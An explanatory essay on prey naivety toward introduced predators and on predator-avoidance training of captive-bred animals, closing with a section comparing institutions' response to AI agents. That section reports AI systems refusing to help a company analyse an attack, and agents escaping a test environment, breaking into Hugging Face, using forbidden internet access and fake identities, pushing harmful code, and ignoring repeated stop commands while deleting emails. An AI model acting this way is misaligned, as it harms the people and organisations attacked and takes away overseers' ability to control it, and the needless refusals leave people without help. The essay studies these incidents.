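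Estimates of the harm done by native predators are also subject to selection bias. A native predator capable of wiping out a local prey species has usually had thousands of years to do so, so experiments on native predators include only prey that can live alongside them. Introduced predators may do more harm partly because they encounter vulnerable prey that they have not yet had time to eliminate.

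Introduced predators also differ a lot from one another. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* reports an experiment in which researchers removed introduced black rats from four woodland sites in Sydney and left them at four others. After 18 months, they caught about half as many garden skinks where the rats remained, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect size was 0.92, compared with 0.40 to 0.91 for native predators and 1.22 to 3.05 for introduced ones in comparable removal experiments pooled by Salo and colleagues. The rats therefore had about the same effect as a fairly harmful native predator.

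The likely reason, according to the paper, is that Australia's skinks have lived with native rats for a very long time. In New Zealand, where reptiles evolved without predatory mammals, numbers of a similar-sized skink increased 30-fold after people controlled rats. This contrast is consistent with experience reducing harm. But it compares two species in two countries, and only about 2% of the Sydney rats' droppings contained skink remains, so these rats may not hunt skinks much.

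### Do prey react less to introduced predators?

The 2020 meta-analysis by Anton and colleagues measured naivety directly, using 40 studies of how prey responded to introduced predators. Prey were naive in fresh water and, contrary to what Cox and Lima had expected, in the sea, but not on land. They were most naive toward predators with no native relative in the same genus.

Naivety declined as prey spent more generations with the predator. Anton and colleagues estimated that prey might need around 200 generations to start showing defensive behaviour. That would take 200 years for a species with a one-year generation and 600 years for one with a three-year generation. If the estimate applies to Atlantic reef fish, they have had far too little time with lionfish to develop these defences.

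Marine snails and bivalves also respond less to introduced predators than to native ones. *Evidence of weaker phenotypic plasticity by prey to novel cues* pooled 274 results on how these animals change when they detect a predator, for example by growing a thicker shell. The average effect size was 1.01 for native predators and 0.25 for introduced ones. But all 82 results for introduced predators came from three species, a starfish and two crabs, one of them the Asian shore crab that New Jersey's clams ignored, so the low average might reflect something about those three species.

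In *Savviness of prey to introduced predators*, Wallach, Ramp and colleagues (2023) reached a very different conclusion about small mammals. Wallach also co-wrote the review that questioned whether foxes and cats wiped out Australia's mammals. Her team pooled 134 experiments from 26 studies in which wild mammals under 5 kilograms smelled a predator of 1 to 14 kilograms. The prey came from 36 species, all living in the same area as the predator.

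The effect size was 0.6 for both native and introduced predators. This is the standardised difference in wariness between the predator's scent and a control, so it can't be compared with the log ratios that measure harm. Mammals were no less wary of introduced predators that were distantly related to the native ones or that hunted in a different way. Wariness did not increase with time since the predator's arrival. Larger prey were warier than smaller prey, whether the predator was native or introduced.

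### Why do the two analyses disagree?

Wallach and colleagues mostly agree with Anton and colleagues about prey on land, where neither group found overall naivety. They disagree about whether relatedness and time matter, which Wallach and colleagues attribute mainly to the choice of studies. Anton and colleagues combined many kinds of animal and included prey that had never lived with the predator, whereas Wallach and colleagues excluded captive-born and relocated animals and all prey that didn't live alongside the predator.

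This choice could hide a brief period of naivety. If mammals learn to fear a new predator within five years, but researchers don't test them until 20 years after it arrives, every population will look wary, and wariness won't increase with time. Wallach and colleagues suggest that something like this happened. They also cite a study in which northern brown bandicoots reacted more strongly to fox scent where foxes lived than where they didn't, as one would expect if bandicoots need experience to recognise foxes.

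Like the Australian cue studies, these studies could test only surviving species. Just one involved a threatened species, the bilby, which responded to cat scent. Wallach and colleagues accept that naivety may have contributed to past extinctions, and that their results can't predict what a newly introduced predator would do.

The average response was 0.6 for both introduced and native predators, but each estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 0.9. If the two estimates are roughly independent, the true responses could differ by about 0.4, so prey could still be considerably less wary of introduced predators.

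Another reason for doubt is that when a study had several controls, Wallach and colleagues used the one with no odour. A 2023 review by Harrison and colleagues found larger effects in tests of antipredator behaviour when the control was blank than when it was a harmless stimulus. An animal that becomes cautious around any strong smell would seem equally wary of native and introduced predators, even if it recognised neither.

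Scent tests like those in the Australian studies can show whether prey notice a predator (level 1), but not whether their response would save them. Even level 1 naivety may last a long time in some land mammals. Tasmania's bandicoots seemed not to avoid yards with dogs or cats, even after about 200 years of living alongside both. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* argues that researchers should test each pair of species instead of assuming that naivety wears off after a fixed time. So Wallach and colleagues' headline claim that available research does not support the naivety hypothesis is too broad. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that small mammals living alongside an introduced predator usually react to its smell.

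### The same test on three continents

Wooster, Ramp and colleagues (2024), in *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness*, tested how small mammals reacted to foxes inside and outside the foxes' native range. At each of six desert sites, two each in Australia, Israel and California, they set out 30 to 40 trays of sand mixed with pieces of peanut and filmed the animals that came to feed. After letting the animals get used to the trays, they recorded two days of normal feeding, then put either a fox dropping or dung from a local grazing animal beside each tray for two more days.

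On all three continents, the mammals spent more time watching for danger when they smelled fox than when they smelled the grazing animal. Australian mammals also spent less time at the trays with fox droppings, while the Israeli and American ones spent more. The amount they ate did not change measurably on any continent.

The vigilance result is better evidence of recognition than a test with a blank control would be, because the animals distinguished fox droppings from other dung. The food result is less informative because even the foxes' native prey left no more food behind near fox droppings, so the measure couldn't have shown whether Australian mammals responded less than they should. The researchers saw animals carrying peanuts away, perhaps to eat or store them somewhere safer, which may explain this result.

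Wooster and colleagues used red fox droppings in Australia and Israel, but in California they used droppings from one captive male kit fox. The Australian mammals had already lived with foxes for more than a century. None of the animals faced a live fox, and the team acknowledges that Australian mammals might still be worse at escaping a real attack.

They then combined their results with those of other experiments on fox scent, 80 in total, and again found no significant difference between native and introduced foxes (p = 0.08). This isn't an independent check on the work of Wallach and colleagues, because the other experiments came from their database.

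### Why would wary prey suffer more?

If land mammals generally notice introduced predators, failure to recognise them can't easily explain why these predators do about twice as much harm as native predators do. Scent tests and predator-removal experiments both measure surviving prey, so the loss of the most naive species doesn't resolve this difficulty. However, the two kinds of study may cover different animals, because the scent tests mostly used common species.

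Aquatic prey do seem naive, but the evidence that introduced predators harm them more than native predators do is weaker than it appears, because it includes few results for some groups. Paolucci and colleagues had 22 results for introduced consumers in fresh water but only four for native ones. For the sea, they had three results for introduced consumers and eight for native ones.

Prey that recognise a predator may still respond in the wrong way or too slowly. In that case naivety would still be the cause, but at a level that scent tests miss. Other explanations don't require naivety.

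**They eat faster.** Faria, Cuthbert and colleagues (2025), in *Non-native species have higher consumption rates than their native counterparts*, compared 125 pairs of introduced and native consumers that researchers had given the same food. Such experiments measure how much an animal eats as food becomes more plentiful. A common model is

amount eaten = aN ÷ (1 + ahN)

where N is the amount of food, a is the attack rate (how effectively the animal finds and catches food) and h is the time it needs to handle each item. When food is scarce, the animal eats about aN. When food is abundant, its consumption approaches a maximum of 1/h.

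According to the paper's abstract, introduced species had a maximum feeding rate 70% higher on average than native species. But its main statistical estimate, a log ratio of 0.285, equals a difference of only 33%, with a range of about 11 to 60%. Introduced species' attack rates were 23% higher, but that difference could be due to chance. Among carnivores, introduced species did not have a clearly higher maximum feeding rate, but their attack rate was about 68% higher.

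When prey are rare, a predator's attack rate affects how much it eats more than its maximum feeding rate does. One example is a predator with an attack rate of 0.5 and a handling time of 0.1. With two prey animals, raising its maximum feeding rate by a third increases what it eats by only 2%, while raising its attack rate by 68% increases it by 58%. With 200 prey animals, the increases are 29% and 4%. A predator with a high attack rate is therefore more likely to eliminate a species that has become scarce.

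This evidence applies poorly to foxes and cats, because most of the consumers were crustaceans or fish and only six of the 125 pairs came from land. A predator's attack rate also depends on its prey, since prey that don't flee are easier to catch. Naivety could therefore explain the faster eating. If it did, the differences should be largest for predators with no native relative. Faria and colleagues found the opposite for maximum consumption, but only eight pairs involved an introduced species with a native relative in the same genus.

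**There are more of them.** The number of prey that die depends on three things:

deaths = number of predators × encounters per predator × chance that an encounter is fatal

Naivety mainly raises the last of these. Paolucci and colleagues compared prey numbers with and without the consumer, which mixes all three. If each predator kills the same share of the prey and the survivors don't breed faster, having 2.4 times as many predators makes the log ratio of those numbers 2.4 times as large, even if the prey are not naive.

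*On lethal and nonlethal impacts of native, alien and intraguild predators* (Salo 2009) describes a case that fits this explanation. People brought cats to Macquarie Island, in the Southern Ocean, soon after its discovery in 1810, and the island's parakeet survived alongside them for decades. Rabbits, introduced in 1879, then fed growing numbers of cats and introduced wekas, and the parakeet was extinct by 1890. Naivety may have made each attack more deadly, but it did not wipe out the parakeets while predators were scarce.

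**Introduced predators often arrive with other changes.** As in Australia, people often clear land and bring livestock at about the time they introduce a predator. Salo warns that many accounts of historical extinctions are anecdotal and that habitat loss may have contributed. This is a serious problem for old records and field surveys, but a smaller one for experiments that remove predators from some sites and leave them at similar ones, because clearing has affected both sets of sites. But clearing can remove cover and make a predator more effective, and these experiments would include the extra deaths in the predator's measured effect.

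### What experiment would settle it?

Researchers would have to vary the experience of the prey while keeping the number of predators the same. They could use one common prey species, taking animals from several populations that have long lived with foxes and several that never have. All of the populations should know the same native predator, such as a quoll. The researchers would then do the following:

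1. Put marked animals from both backgrounds into large fenced plots with the same cover and food.
2. Add foxes to some plots and an equal number of quolls to others, and leave some without predators.
3. Record how the prey behave, how often predators attack them, and how many die.

Suppose the quolls kill 20% of the prey from each background (all figures here are invented). The main explanations then predict different numbers of deaths in the plots with foxes.

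| Why foxes do more harm | Prey new to foxes | Prey used to foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Naivety | 50% die | 20% die |
| Foxes are better hunters | 50% die | 50% die |
| Foxes are usually more numerous | 20% die | 20% die |

A mixed result is likely. If 50% of inexperienced prey and 35% of experienced prey died, experience would have removed half of the extra harm.

The second row would be hard to interpret. After a century with foxes, experienced prey might have learned to flee but not fast enough, and so die as often as inexperienced prey. To separate lasting naivety from exceptional hunting skill, researchers would also need to know how often similar prey escape foxes where foxes are native. Wooster and colleagues have studied suitable communities in Israel, but they would need to record attacks by live foxes.

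The closest existing studies test only part of this design. *Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship* found that inexperienced crayfish responded less to predators and died more often. Unlike scent tests, it links wariness to survival. But the researchers tethered the crayfish to measure survival in the field, so the results don't show how well free crayfish would have escaped.

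## Can captive-bred and reintroduced animals be taught to avoid predators?

Conservationists often breed threatened animals in captivity or behind fences and then release them where predators live. Many soon die. *Reversing the effects of evolutionary prey naiveté through controlled predator exposure* (Ross, Letnic and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 123 of 380 Australian translocations between 1880 and 2009 succeeded. Introduced predators contributed to 80% of the failures among mammals.

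Naivety is only one possible reason that predators kill released animals. Released animals also don't know the area, and captive-bred ones often wander a long way or behave abnormally. Blumstein et al. (2006) found that captive Vancouver Island marmots could still tell predators from other animals, so training them to recognise predators would have taught them little. It therefore makes sense to test animals before training them.

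### Pairing a predator with a fright

In *Training Captive-Bred or Translocated Animals to Avoid Predators*, Griffin, Blumstein and Evans (2000) describe the standard method, classical conditioning. A trainer presents a predator's image, scent or call just before something frightening, such as a chase, a loud noise or the alarm call of the animal's own species. After a few repetitions, the predator alone should frighten the animal. They recommend using models rather than live predators, which may attack, carry disease or behave unpredictably.

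Conditioning teaches an animal to respond to a new trigger with a defence it already has. Griffin and her co-authors therefore expected it to work better for ontogenetically naive animals than for evolutionarily naive ones, and better when the new predator hunts like a familiar one. To teach an entirely new way of escaping, a trainer would have to reward the animal step by step, which is impractical before a release.

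In *Learning specificity in acquired predator recognition*, Griffin, Evans and Blumstein (2001) tried the method on 16 captive-bred tammar wallabies that had probably never met a fox.

1. They moved each wallaby to its own yard and waited until it fed calmly while somebody watched from a hide. This took about five days.
2. They showed it a stuffed fox, cat, young goat and wallaby, as well as the empty cart that carried the models. Each appeared for one minute, in random order. In a sixth trial they showed it nothing.
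3. They gave eight of the wallabies four training sessions. The fox appeared, and three to five seconds later a masked person with a net came in and chased the wallaby back and forth as if to catch it.
4. The other eight saw the fox for as long and went through the same chases, but at least 25 minutes separated the two events, and either could come first.
5. They then repeated the six tests from step 2 in a new random order.

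When the fox appeared after training, the wallabies for which it had signalled a chase relaxed less and watched more than the other eight. Both groups had seen the fox and the net equally often, so stress or familiarity can't explain the difference. The first group also became warier of the cat, which had never appeared before a chase.

The goat was the control for novelty because it was harmless but about the same size as the fox and just as unfamiliar. If the wallabies had learned to fear any strange animal, they should have become warier of the goat too, and they did not. This result is tentative, because a direct comparison between the fox and the goat fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.093), and with eight wallabies in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest fear of goats.

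Tammar wallabies were also a fairly easy case, since untrained ones already watch model foxes and cats more than an empty cart. Even so, small details of the method mattered. In pilot trials, they did not learn when the researchers paired a predator with the foot-thumps that wallabies use as an alarm.

### Fear in a pen and survival in the wild

In 2000, Griffin and her co-authors knew of only two experiments that had measured whether predator training improved survival after release. Training helped masked bobwhites, a kind of quail, but not Siberian polecats, although trained polecats had learned to take cover more quickly from a model badger.

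In *Can predator avoidance training improve reintroduction outcomes for the greater bilby*, Moseby, Cameron and Crisp (2012) also found that training changed behaviour without improving survival. In an area without predators, bilbies trained to recognise cats changed burrows more often than untrained ones, and they moved when they smelled a predator. But when the researchers released bilbies among cats and foxes, the trained ones survived no better than the untrained ones.

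The training may still have been useful. Both groups survived well for the first six months, which left little room for improvement. The untrained bilbies also seemed wary, perhaps because they had learned from trained bilbies or from rabbits that shared their burrows.

Captive eastern barred bandicoots did not treat cat scent as a sign of danger until Taylor, Coetsee and colleagues (2021, *Sniffing out danger*) paired cat urine with a blast of compressed air or the sudden movement of an automatic bin lid over three sessions. The team released six trained and five untrained bandicoots on an island with cats, and both groups were still surviving well seven months later.

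The evidence is better for prairie dogs, which are burrowing ground squirrels. Shier and Owings (2007), in *Effects of social learning on predator training and postrelease survival*, showed captive-reared juveniles a ferret, a rattlesnake, a hawk and a harmless cottontail rabbit. According to Ross and colleagues, juveniles that trained with an experienced adult survived better after release than those that trained without one, and about as well as wild-reared juveniles.

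Watching others can also help animals survive, without a human trainer. Left on their own, young Siberian jays ignore model predators. In *Naive Juveniles Are More Likely to Become Breeders after Witnessing Predator Mobbing*, young jays that had watched experienced jays mob a model goshawk were much more likely to survive their first winter.

Training with a live predator may also work better than training with a model. In Saudi Arabia, researchers trained captive-bred houbara bustards (large ground birds) with either a live muzzled fox or a model fox. Only the birds trained with the live fox survived better after release.

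Training with live predators doesn't always succeed, though. The Hawaiian crow has been extinct in the wild since 2002. After native hawks killed some of the first birds that conservationists released in 2016, trainers used a live hawk to prepare later groups. Those birds did better at first, but hawks kept killing some of them, and in 2020 conservationists took the survivors back into captivity.

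Moseby and colleagues noted in 2015 that whenever training had improved the survival of captive-bred animals, the predator was native. This fits the prediction that conditioning works best when it revives an inherited defence. The successes are therefore weak evidence that training can protect Australian mammals from introduced foxes and cats.

Overall verdicts on training vary. *Predator-awareness training in terrestrial vertebrates* (Rowell, Magrath and Magrath) describes it as highly successful in aquatic animals. *Pre-release experience with a heterospecific competitor increases fitness* (Shier, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) calls it a proven method in many kinds of animal, citing a 2019 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Sperry and DeGregorio among other sources. That analysis also covered enriched housing and "soft release", in which animals settle in at the site before release, so a general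 benefit from preparing animals would not show that fear training works.

Conservation Evidence's *Train captive-bred mammals to avoid predators* gives a more cautious rating, "unknown effectiveness", based on just two studies. In one, 22 rufous hare-wallabies spent 37 to 45% of their time out of sight of a model fox or cat after training, compared with 27 to 33% before. That study had no untrained group, so the hare-wallabies might have become warier even without training.

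### Living with a few real cats

Moseby and colleagues proposed training prey with real predators instead of a stuffed fox. Managers would put a few sterilised cats or foxes into a large fenced area with a healthy population of naive prey, and keep another population next door as insurance. They would remove the predators if too many prey died. Prey could learn from attacks and from one another. Natural selection would also favour any trait that helped them survive, including ones biologists would not think to measure.

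West, Letnic and colleagues tested whether living with cats could teach burrowing bettongs to avoid predators, in *Predator exposure improves anti-predator responses in a threatened mammal* (2017). They worked at Arid Recovery, a fenced reserve of 123 square kilometres in South Australia. In October 2014 they moved 352 bettongs into a 26-square-kilometre paddock that held one feral cat, and they added five more cats between June and August 2015. They moved other bettongs to a cat-free paddock as a control. Both groups came from island stock that had lived largely without mammalian predators for more than 7,000 years.

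After 18 months, the bettongs that lived with cats had longer flight initiation distances than the control group and approached food trays more slowly. Fleeing from a person may show only general nervousness, but *Exposure to a novel predator induces visual predator recognition by naïve prey*, by Steindler, Blumstein and colleagues, reported that bettongs that lived with cats approached a model cat more cautiously than a model rabbit or a bucket. Bettongs without predators did not react to the model cat. In 2021 Tay and colleagues reported that exposure to predators had also improved the bettongs' escape behaviour. All three studies measured behaviour rather than survival after release.

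Ross and colleagues measured survival in two groups of bilbies. One group had lived for two years with cats, at densities of 0.04 to 0.35 cats per square kilometre, and the other had lived without them. In a small pen, the cat-exposed bilbies at first moved less and stayed in cover more than the others, but the difference was gone after ten minutes.

In June 2017 the researchers released both groups into a third paddock, which had more cats. They put radio transmitters on 21 bilbies from each group and tracked them for up to 40 days. Fourteen died, 12 lost their transmitters, and 16 were still alive with working transmitters at the end. The cat-exposed bilbies were more likely to survive and less likely to be killed by cats.

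This is the best evidence so far that naive mammals can become better, before release, at surviving an introduced predator. But each group came from a single paddock, and the paddock with cats also had rabbits, while the other was usually free of them. The researchers released every bilby into a rabbit warren, so the cat-exposed bilbies may have had an advantage because they were used to rabbits.

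### Did the animals learn, or did cats remove the careless ones?

The change in the bettongs' flight distances suggests learning. West and colleagues measured the same collared bettongs before and after the move, so the deaths of bold animals alone can't explain the change. The food-tray results could reflect either learning or the deaths of bold animals, because the team could not identify individual bettongs in the earlier videos.

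Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the bilby study can't separate the two. Researchers found bilby remains in cats' droppings and stomachs, so cats did kill some bilbies during the two years, but nobody knows how many.

The answer affects whether the exposure was worthwhile. Suppose, using invented figures, that managers have 100 bilbies and half are careful enough to survive a release among cats.

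| What happens before release | Killed in the paddock | Released | Alive after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure to cats | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Cats kill the careless bilbies and none learn | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Many bilbies learn | 20 | 80 | 60 |

In the second row, survival after release doubles from 50% to 100%, yet no more bilbies are alive than if the managers had done nothing, because the cats killed the careless ones before release. Selection helps only if the survivors breed and pass on their caution. At Arid Recovery the bilbies had time to breed, and camera records suggest that their numbers grew despite the cats. A common-garden experiment could show whether their young inherit caution.

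Selection also reduces genetic diversity. Moseby and colleagues accept this loss, arguing that a larger population in the wild would eventually make up for it and that most diversity is lost anyway when predators kill released animals. They defend the suffering of individual prey in a similar way. Both arguments depend on the population recovering, and 40 days of tracking is too short to show whether it does.

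A gentler approach might be to expose prey to native predators first. Van der Weyde et al. (2022) suggest that this could be an intermediate step for naive prey, which should learn more quickly about predators their ancestors encountered. If the multipredator hypothesis is right, some of this wariness should carry over to cats and foxes.

### When is training pointless?

Training can fail because it addresses the wrong danger, as when dingoes killed many of the toad-trained quolls in Kakadu. Captive animals may also be naive about competitors. Shier and colleagues prepared endangered Pacific pocket mice for release by letting half of them spend time with a kangaroo rat, a much larger rodent that competes with them for food. Over three years they released 71 mice inside a fence, which allowed them to treat disappearances as deaths. Females that had met a kangaroo rat survived better and bred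 more successfully than control females. One mouse died in a training trial, and the team had to separate the remaining pairs with wire mesh.

The effects of training can also fade. In experiments that Griffin and colleagues reviewed in 2000, some animals still feared a predator two or three months after training, while others had lost the fear within 30 days to eight months. Encounters with wild predators may reinforce the training, but only in animals that survive them.

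Training is least useful against level 3 naivety, when even the prey's best response fails. A marine iguana that learns to run from a dog still starts too late. Moseby and colleagues cite a review suggesting that there may be no safe density of introduced predators for kangaroos and their relatives. If so, teaching these animals to recognise a fox would achieve little unless they also became better at escaping.

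Even effective training can be overwhelmed by numbers. If each encounter with a predator kills an animal with probability p, its chance of surviving n encounters is

survival = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose training halves an animal's chance of being killed each time it meets a predator, from 50% to 25%. An animal that meets a predator twice before it breeds then has a 56% chance of surviving, up from 25%. If it meets a predator ten times, its chance of surviving rises from 0.1% to only about 6%. Training therefore works best alongside predator control, which reduces the number of encounters.

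No one knows how long managers would have to keep controlling predators. Katherine Moseby says in UNSW's *Predator exposure can help vulnerable species survive in the wild* (2019) that native species may need decades or even centuries to develop the skills to cope with feral cats and foxes.

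## Would human institutions be naive toward novel AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or networks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In September, the TIME article *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) proposed invasive species as a guide to the risk of AI systems escaping.

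If the comparison is sound, a bank or government department could, like New Jersey's clams, have defences that work against familiar enemies but respond poorly to a new one.

### Who compares AI agents to invasive species?

The comparison predates the July attack. The World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018) described a hypothetical scenario in which low-level algorithms run out of control and choke off the internet.

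In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) explained why harmful agents might spread. Companies will give agents different instructions and copy the ones that do best. An agent told "never break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law", so it will generally do worse. After many rounds of copying, selfish agents should become common even if no developer wants them. An appendix compares dangerous agents to an invasive species.

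In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned about "evolvable AI", AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* credits them with the comparison in its headline, but nobody it quotes uses the phrase "invasive species". According to the article, they compare AI to bacteria that evolved antibiotic resistance and pests that evolved pesticide resistance. They see less danger while people choose which systems to copy, as breeders do, but Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that a system could still escape and "run feral".

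Boudry replied that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation, and that the stakes are high enough that people should act before the danger is obvious. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want a measurable way to decide when a system is evolvable enough to need controls.

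These writers mostly discuss the invader and how AI systems might multiply or evolve, but naivety is a trait of the natives, which here are human institutions. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) comes closer to addressing it, arguing that scientific institutions evolved around the capacities and limits of human researchers, which agents do not share. For example, a journal can ask two experts to read every submission because a paper usually takes months to write. If agents submitted a hundred papers a day, that safeguard would fail even if every reviewer knew where the papers came from.

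### What would a naive institution do?

Suppose a town council gives small grants to local charities through an online form. Somebody tells an AI agent to raise money for a project, and the agent applies under 200 invented names.

- **Level 1.** Nobody at the council notices, and it pays.
- **Level 2.** A clerk notices something odd about one application and takes it for the work of one dishonest person. She rejects it and writes to the applicant, while the other 199 go through.
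- **Level 3.** The council works out what is happening and decides to check every applicant's identity in person. The committee takes three months to approve the change, and by then the money has gone.

The council could also over-respond by closing the online form, which would shut out small charities that have nobody free to visit the office.

Unlike a rat, an institution can be at several levels of naivety at once. The clerk may have noticed the agent while the treasurer has not, and the council does nothing until the clerk tells the treasurer.

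An institution's laws and procedures are its equivalent of inherited experience, and many of them exist because of some past fraud. How well they prepare it for AI agents depends on whether agents belong to a familiar archetype, one that existing defences already work against. The score on the experience index that Saul and colleagues proposed therefore depends heavily on how agents are grouped. If they belong with human hackers, spam programs and dishonest employees, the council already knows three similar threats and scores 0.75. If the group is intruders that work as a thousand cooperating copies with nobody directing them, the council may know none and score 0.

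### Who noticed the agents in July?

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack in August. It gives an unusually detailed record of who noticed what.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the message board |
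| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a security test | On-call staff advised that they need not stop the test |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service | OpenAI took the service offline, tightened its controls and resumed security tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | It had already contained the attack and gone to the police |
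| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network | The next day it linked this to Hugging Face, told the company and began containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible | |

Somebody at OpenAI had therefore seen agents breaking the rules more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face on 11 to 13 July. Yet in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Guam's poultry keepers were like that internal team, because they knew about the snake long before any biologist asked them.

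The decision of 27 June looks like level 2. The responders saw the activity and traced it correctly, but handled it as part of a test rather than as an intrusion. Most strange activity on a network built for testing is presumably harmless, so they would have considered danger unlikely from the start. The repair of early July looks like level 3, because it was the right kind of response but agents got out by another route the day after the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

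Hugging Face did much better. It announced the attack five days before OpenAI said whose models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then it had correctly identified the intruder as an autonomous AI agent, although it did not know who was behind the attack. It also went to the police, as a company would about a human criminal, so that part of its response could be called level 2. This mattered little, because Hugging Face could shut the intruder out without knowing where it came from.

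The attack also revealed an over-response. When Hugging Face asked leading American AI systems to help analyse the attack, the systems refused because of safety guardrails meant to stop attackers, and the company turned to a Chinese model instead (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI bot’s rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*, 2026).

### Agents that nobody reported for months

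OpenAI agents entered an abandoned German-language programming wiki from May onwards, according to *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αρχίζει να ξεφεύγει από τον ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (enikos.gr), a Greek summary of a New York Times article. Outside researchers made this public in September. OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

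We can learn little about naivety from this case, since an abandoned website has nobody to notice an intruder. A company that knows about its agents and says nothing can leave other institutions naive, even though it isn't naive itself.

In October, a volunteer group called Swarmchasers described a "fleet" of agents on a cloud platform run by the Chinese company Tencent. The agents had probed protected systems while trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. The volunteers found no evidence that the agents reached private data. Tencent then confirmed that the activity came from tests of other companies' models (Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*).

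An innocent purpose like this may make agents harder to recognise, because fraud investigators often ask who stands to gain, and nobody gains much from a zoo entrance. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, which began when a man asked his AI assistant to book a place in a full fitness class.

### A defence that did not need to recognise the agent

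In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that two agents it was evaluating had acted against real people and organisations without permission. According to The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?*, one of them, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, used fake identities online, tried to fool a software engineer and tried to get an open-source project to accept harmful code. Business Standard reported that month that the project's maintainer rejected the code.

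Open-source projects accept contributions from strangers, so maintainers have long had reason to check all code, whoever sends it. These checks can stop a malicious AI agent even if the maintainer doesn't recognise it as one, just as a thick shell can stop a crab that the prey doesn't recognise. When a maintainer rejects a malicious agent's code, that is therefore good evidence that an existing defence also works against AI agents, but not that the maintainer recognised one.

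An opinion article in Fortune (2026) describes two less comfortable encounters. A software engineer rejected code from an agent, which then published an attack on him. Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that agents behave, immediately and repeatedly told her own agent to stop when it began deleting her emails in bulk, but it carried on. Yue was about as experienced as anyone could be, and the obvious response still failed, which makes this an example of level 3 naivety.

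### Can people recognise an AI, and resist it?

People are bad at telling an AI from a person in conversation. In 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego had participants talk to a human and an AI system at the same time and then say which was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like a human, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time (CASSE, *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

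Those judges knew that one of their two partners was an AI. A clerk answering emails usually has no such warning and may be worse at spotting one. But institutions don't have to rely on conversation. A bank can check identity documents and payment records, which a fluent chat doesn't change.

Recognising an AI might not protect people from it. Hendrycks warns that agents may learn enough about human psychology to manipulate people.

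If an AI persuaded people unusually well, that alone would not show they were naive, because the AI might simply argue better than a person does. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare people with a lot of experience of AI persuasion and people with little. If the AI persuaded both groups equally often, experience would offer no protection.

### Institutions can prepare for what they have never met

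Unlike a clam, which cannot dig deeper in anticipation of a crab that has not arrived yet, people can and do prepare for things that have not happened. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, points out that he and others had foreseen such incidents and warned about them for years. OpenAI had put its agents in an isolated environment because it thought letting them loose was risky. The isolation failed, but the attempt shows that the company was not wholly naive.

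People can also learn from an attack on somebody else. Hugging Face published its warning within days. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to models with stronger cybersecurity abilities to help it improve its defences. By the end of July, American lawmakers had introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would require AI companies to have a way to shut down their systems.

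Radio Ecoshock describes a proposal for an "AI Influence Observatory", through which universities, charities and international bodies would routinely share warnings and work together against swarms of AI personas that try to sway public opinion.

Existing defences may also be good enough if institutions use them. Sourbut notes that cybercrime costs trillions of dollars a year but calls it "largely manageable", because defenders keep finding and repairing weaknesses. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* quotes two specialists who blame ordinary carelessness for the July attack. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, calls the test environments' security "extremely lax", and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the attack an example of negligence.

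This is a serious objection because if a competent human hacker could have got out of the same environment, OpenAI's defences were weak against everyone, and the novelty of the agents explains little. But while lax security may explain how the agents got out, it explains less well why staff who had traced the activity decided that it could continue.

The comparison with introduced species may be misleading. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides important issues, and "invasive" could have the same fault. Lionfish feed and breed without human help, while the agents in the July attack began as a company's own test. Sourbut distinguishes breaking in and breaking out, which have both happened, from full escape, which he considers hypothetical but perhaps close. On that account, the July agents were more like animals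 that got out of an enclosure for a few days than like an established population, and the company remained responsible for them.

### Does the ignorance run one way?

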